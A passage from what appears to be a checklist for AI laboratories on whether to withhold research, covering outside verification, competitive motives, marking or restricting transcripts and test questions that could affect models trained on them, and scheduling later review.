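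6. **Who outside the laboratory can check what it withholds?** If nobody can, it should give vetted researchers access or claim less.
7. **Would it make the same choice if it had no competitors, and would it want every other laboratory to do the same?** Someone with no commercial stake should help to answer this.
8. **Could the material affect models trained on it?** Transcripts and test questions need a marker or restricted access.
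9. **When will the laboratory reconsider?** It can still publish later what it withholds now, so it should record its reasons and set a date for looking at them again.
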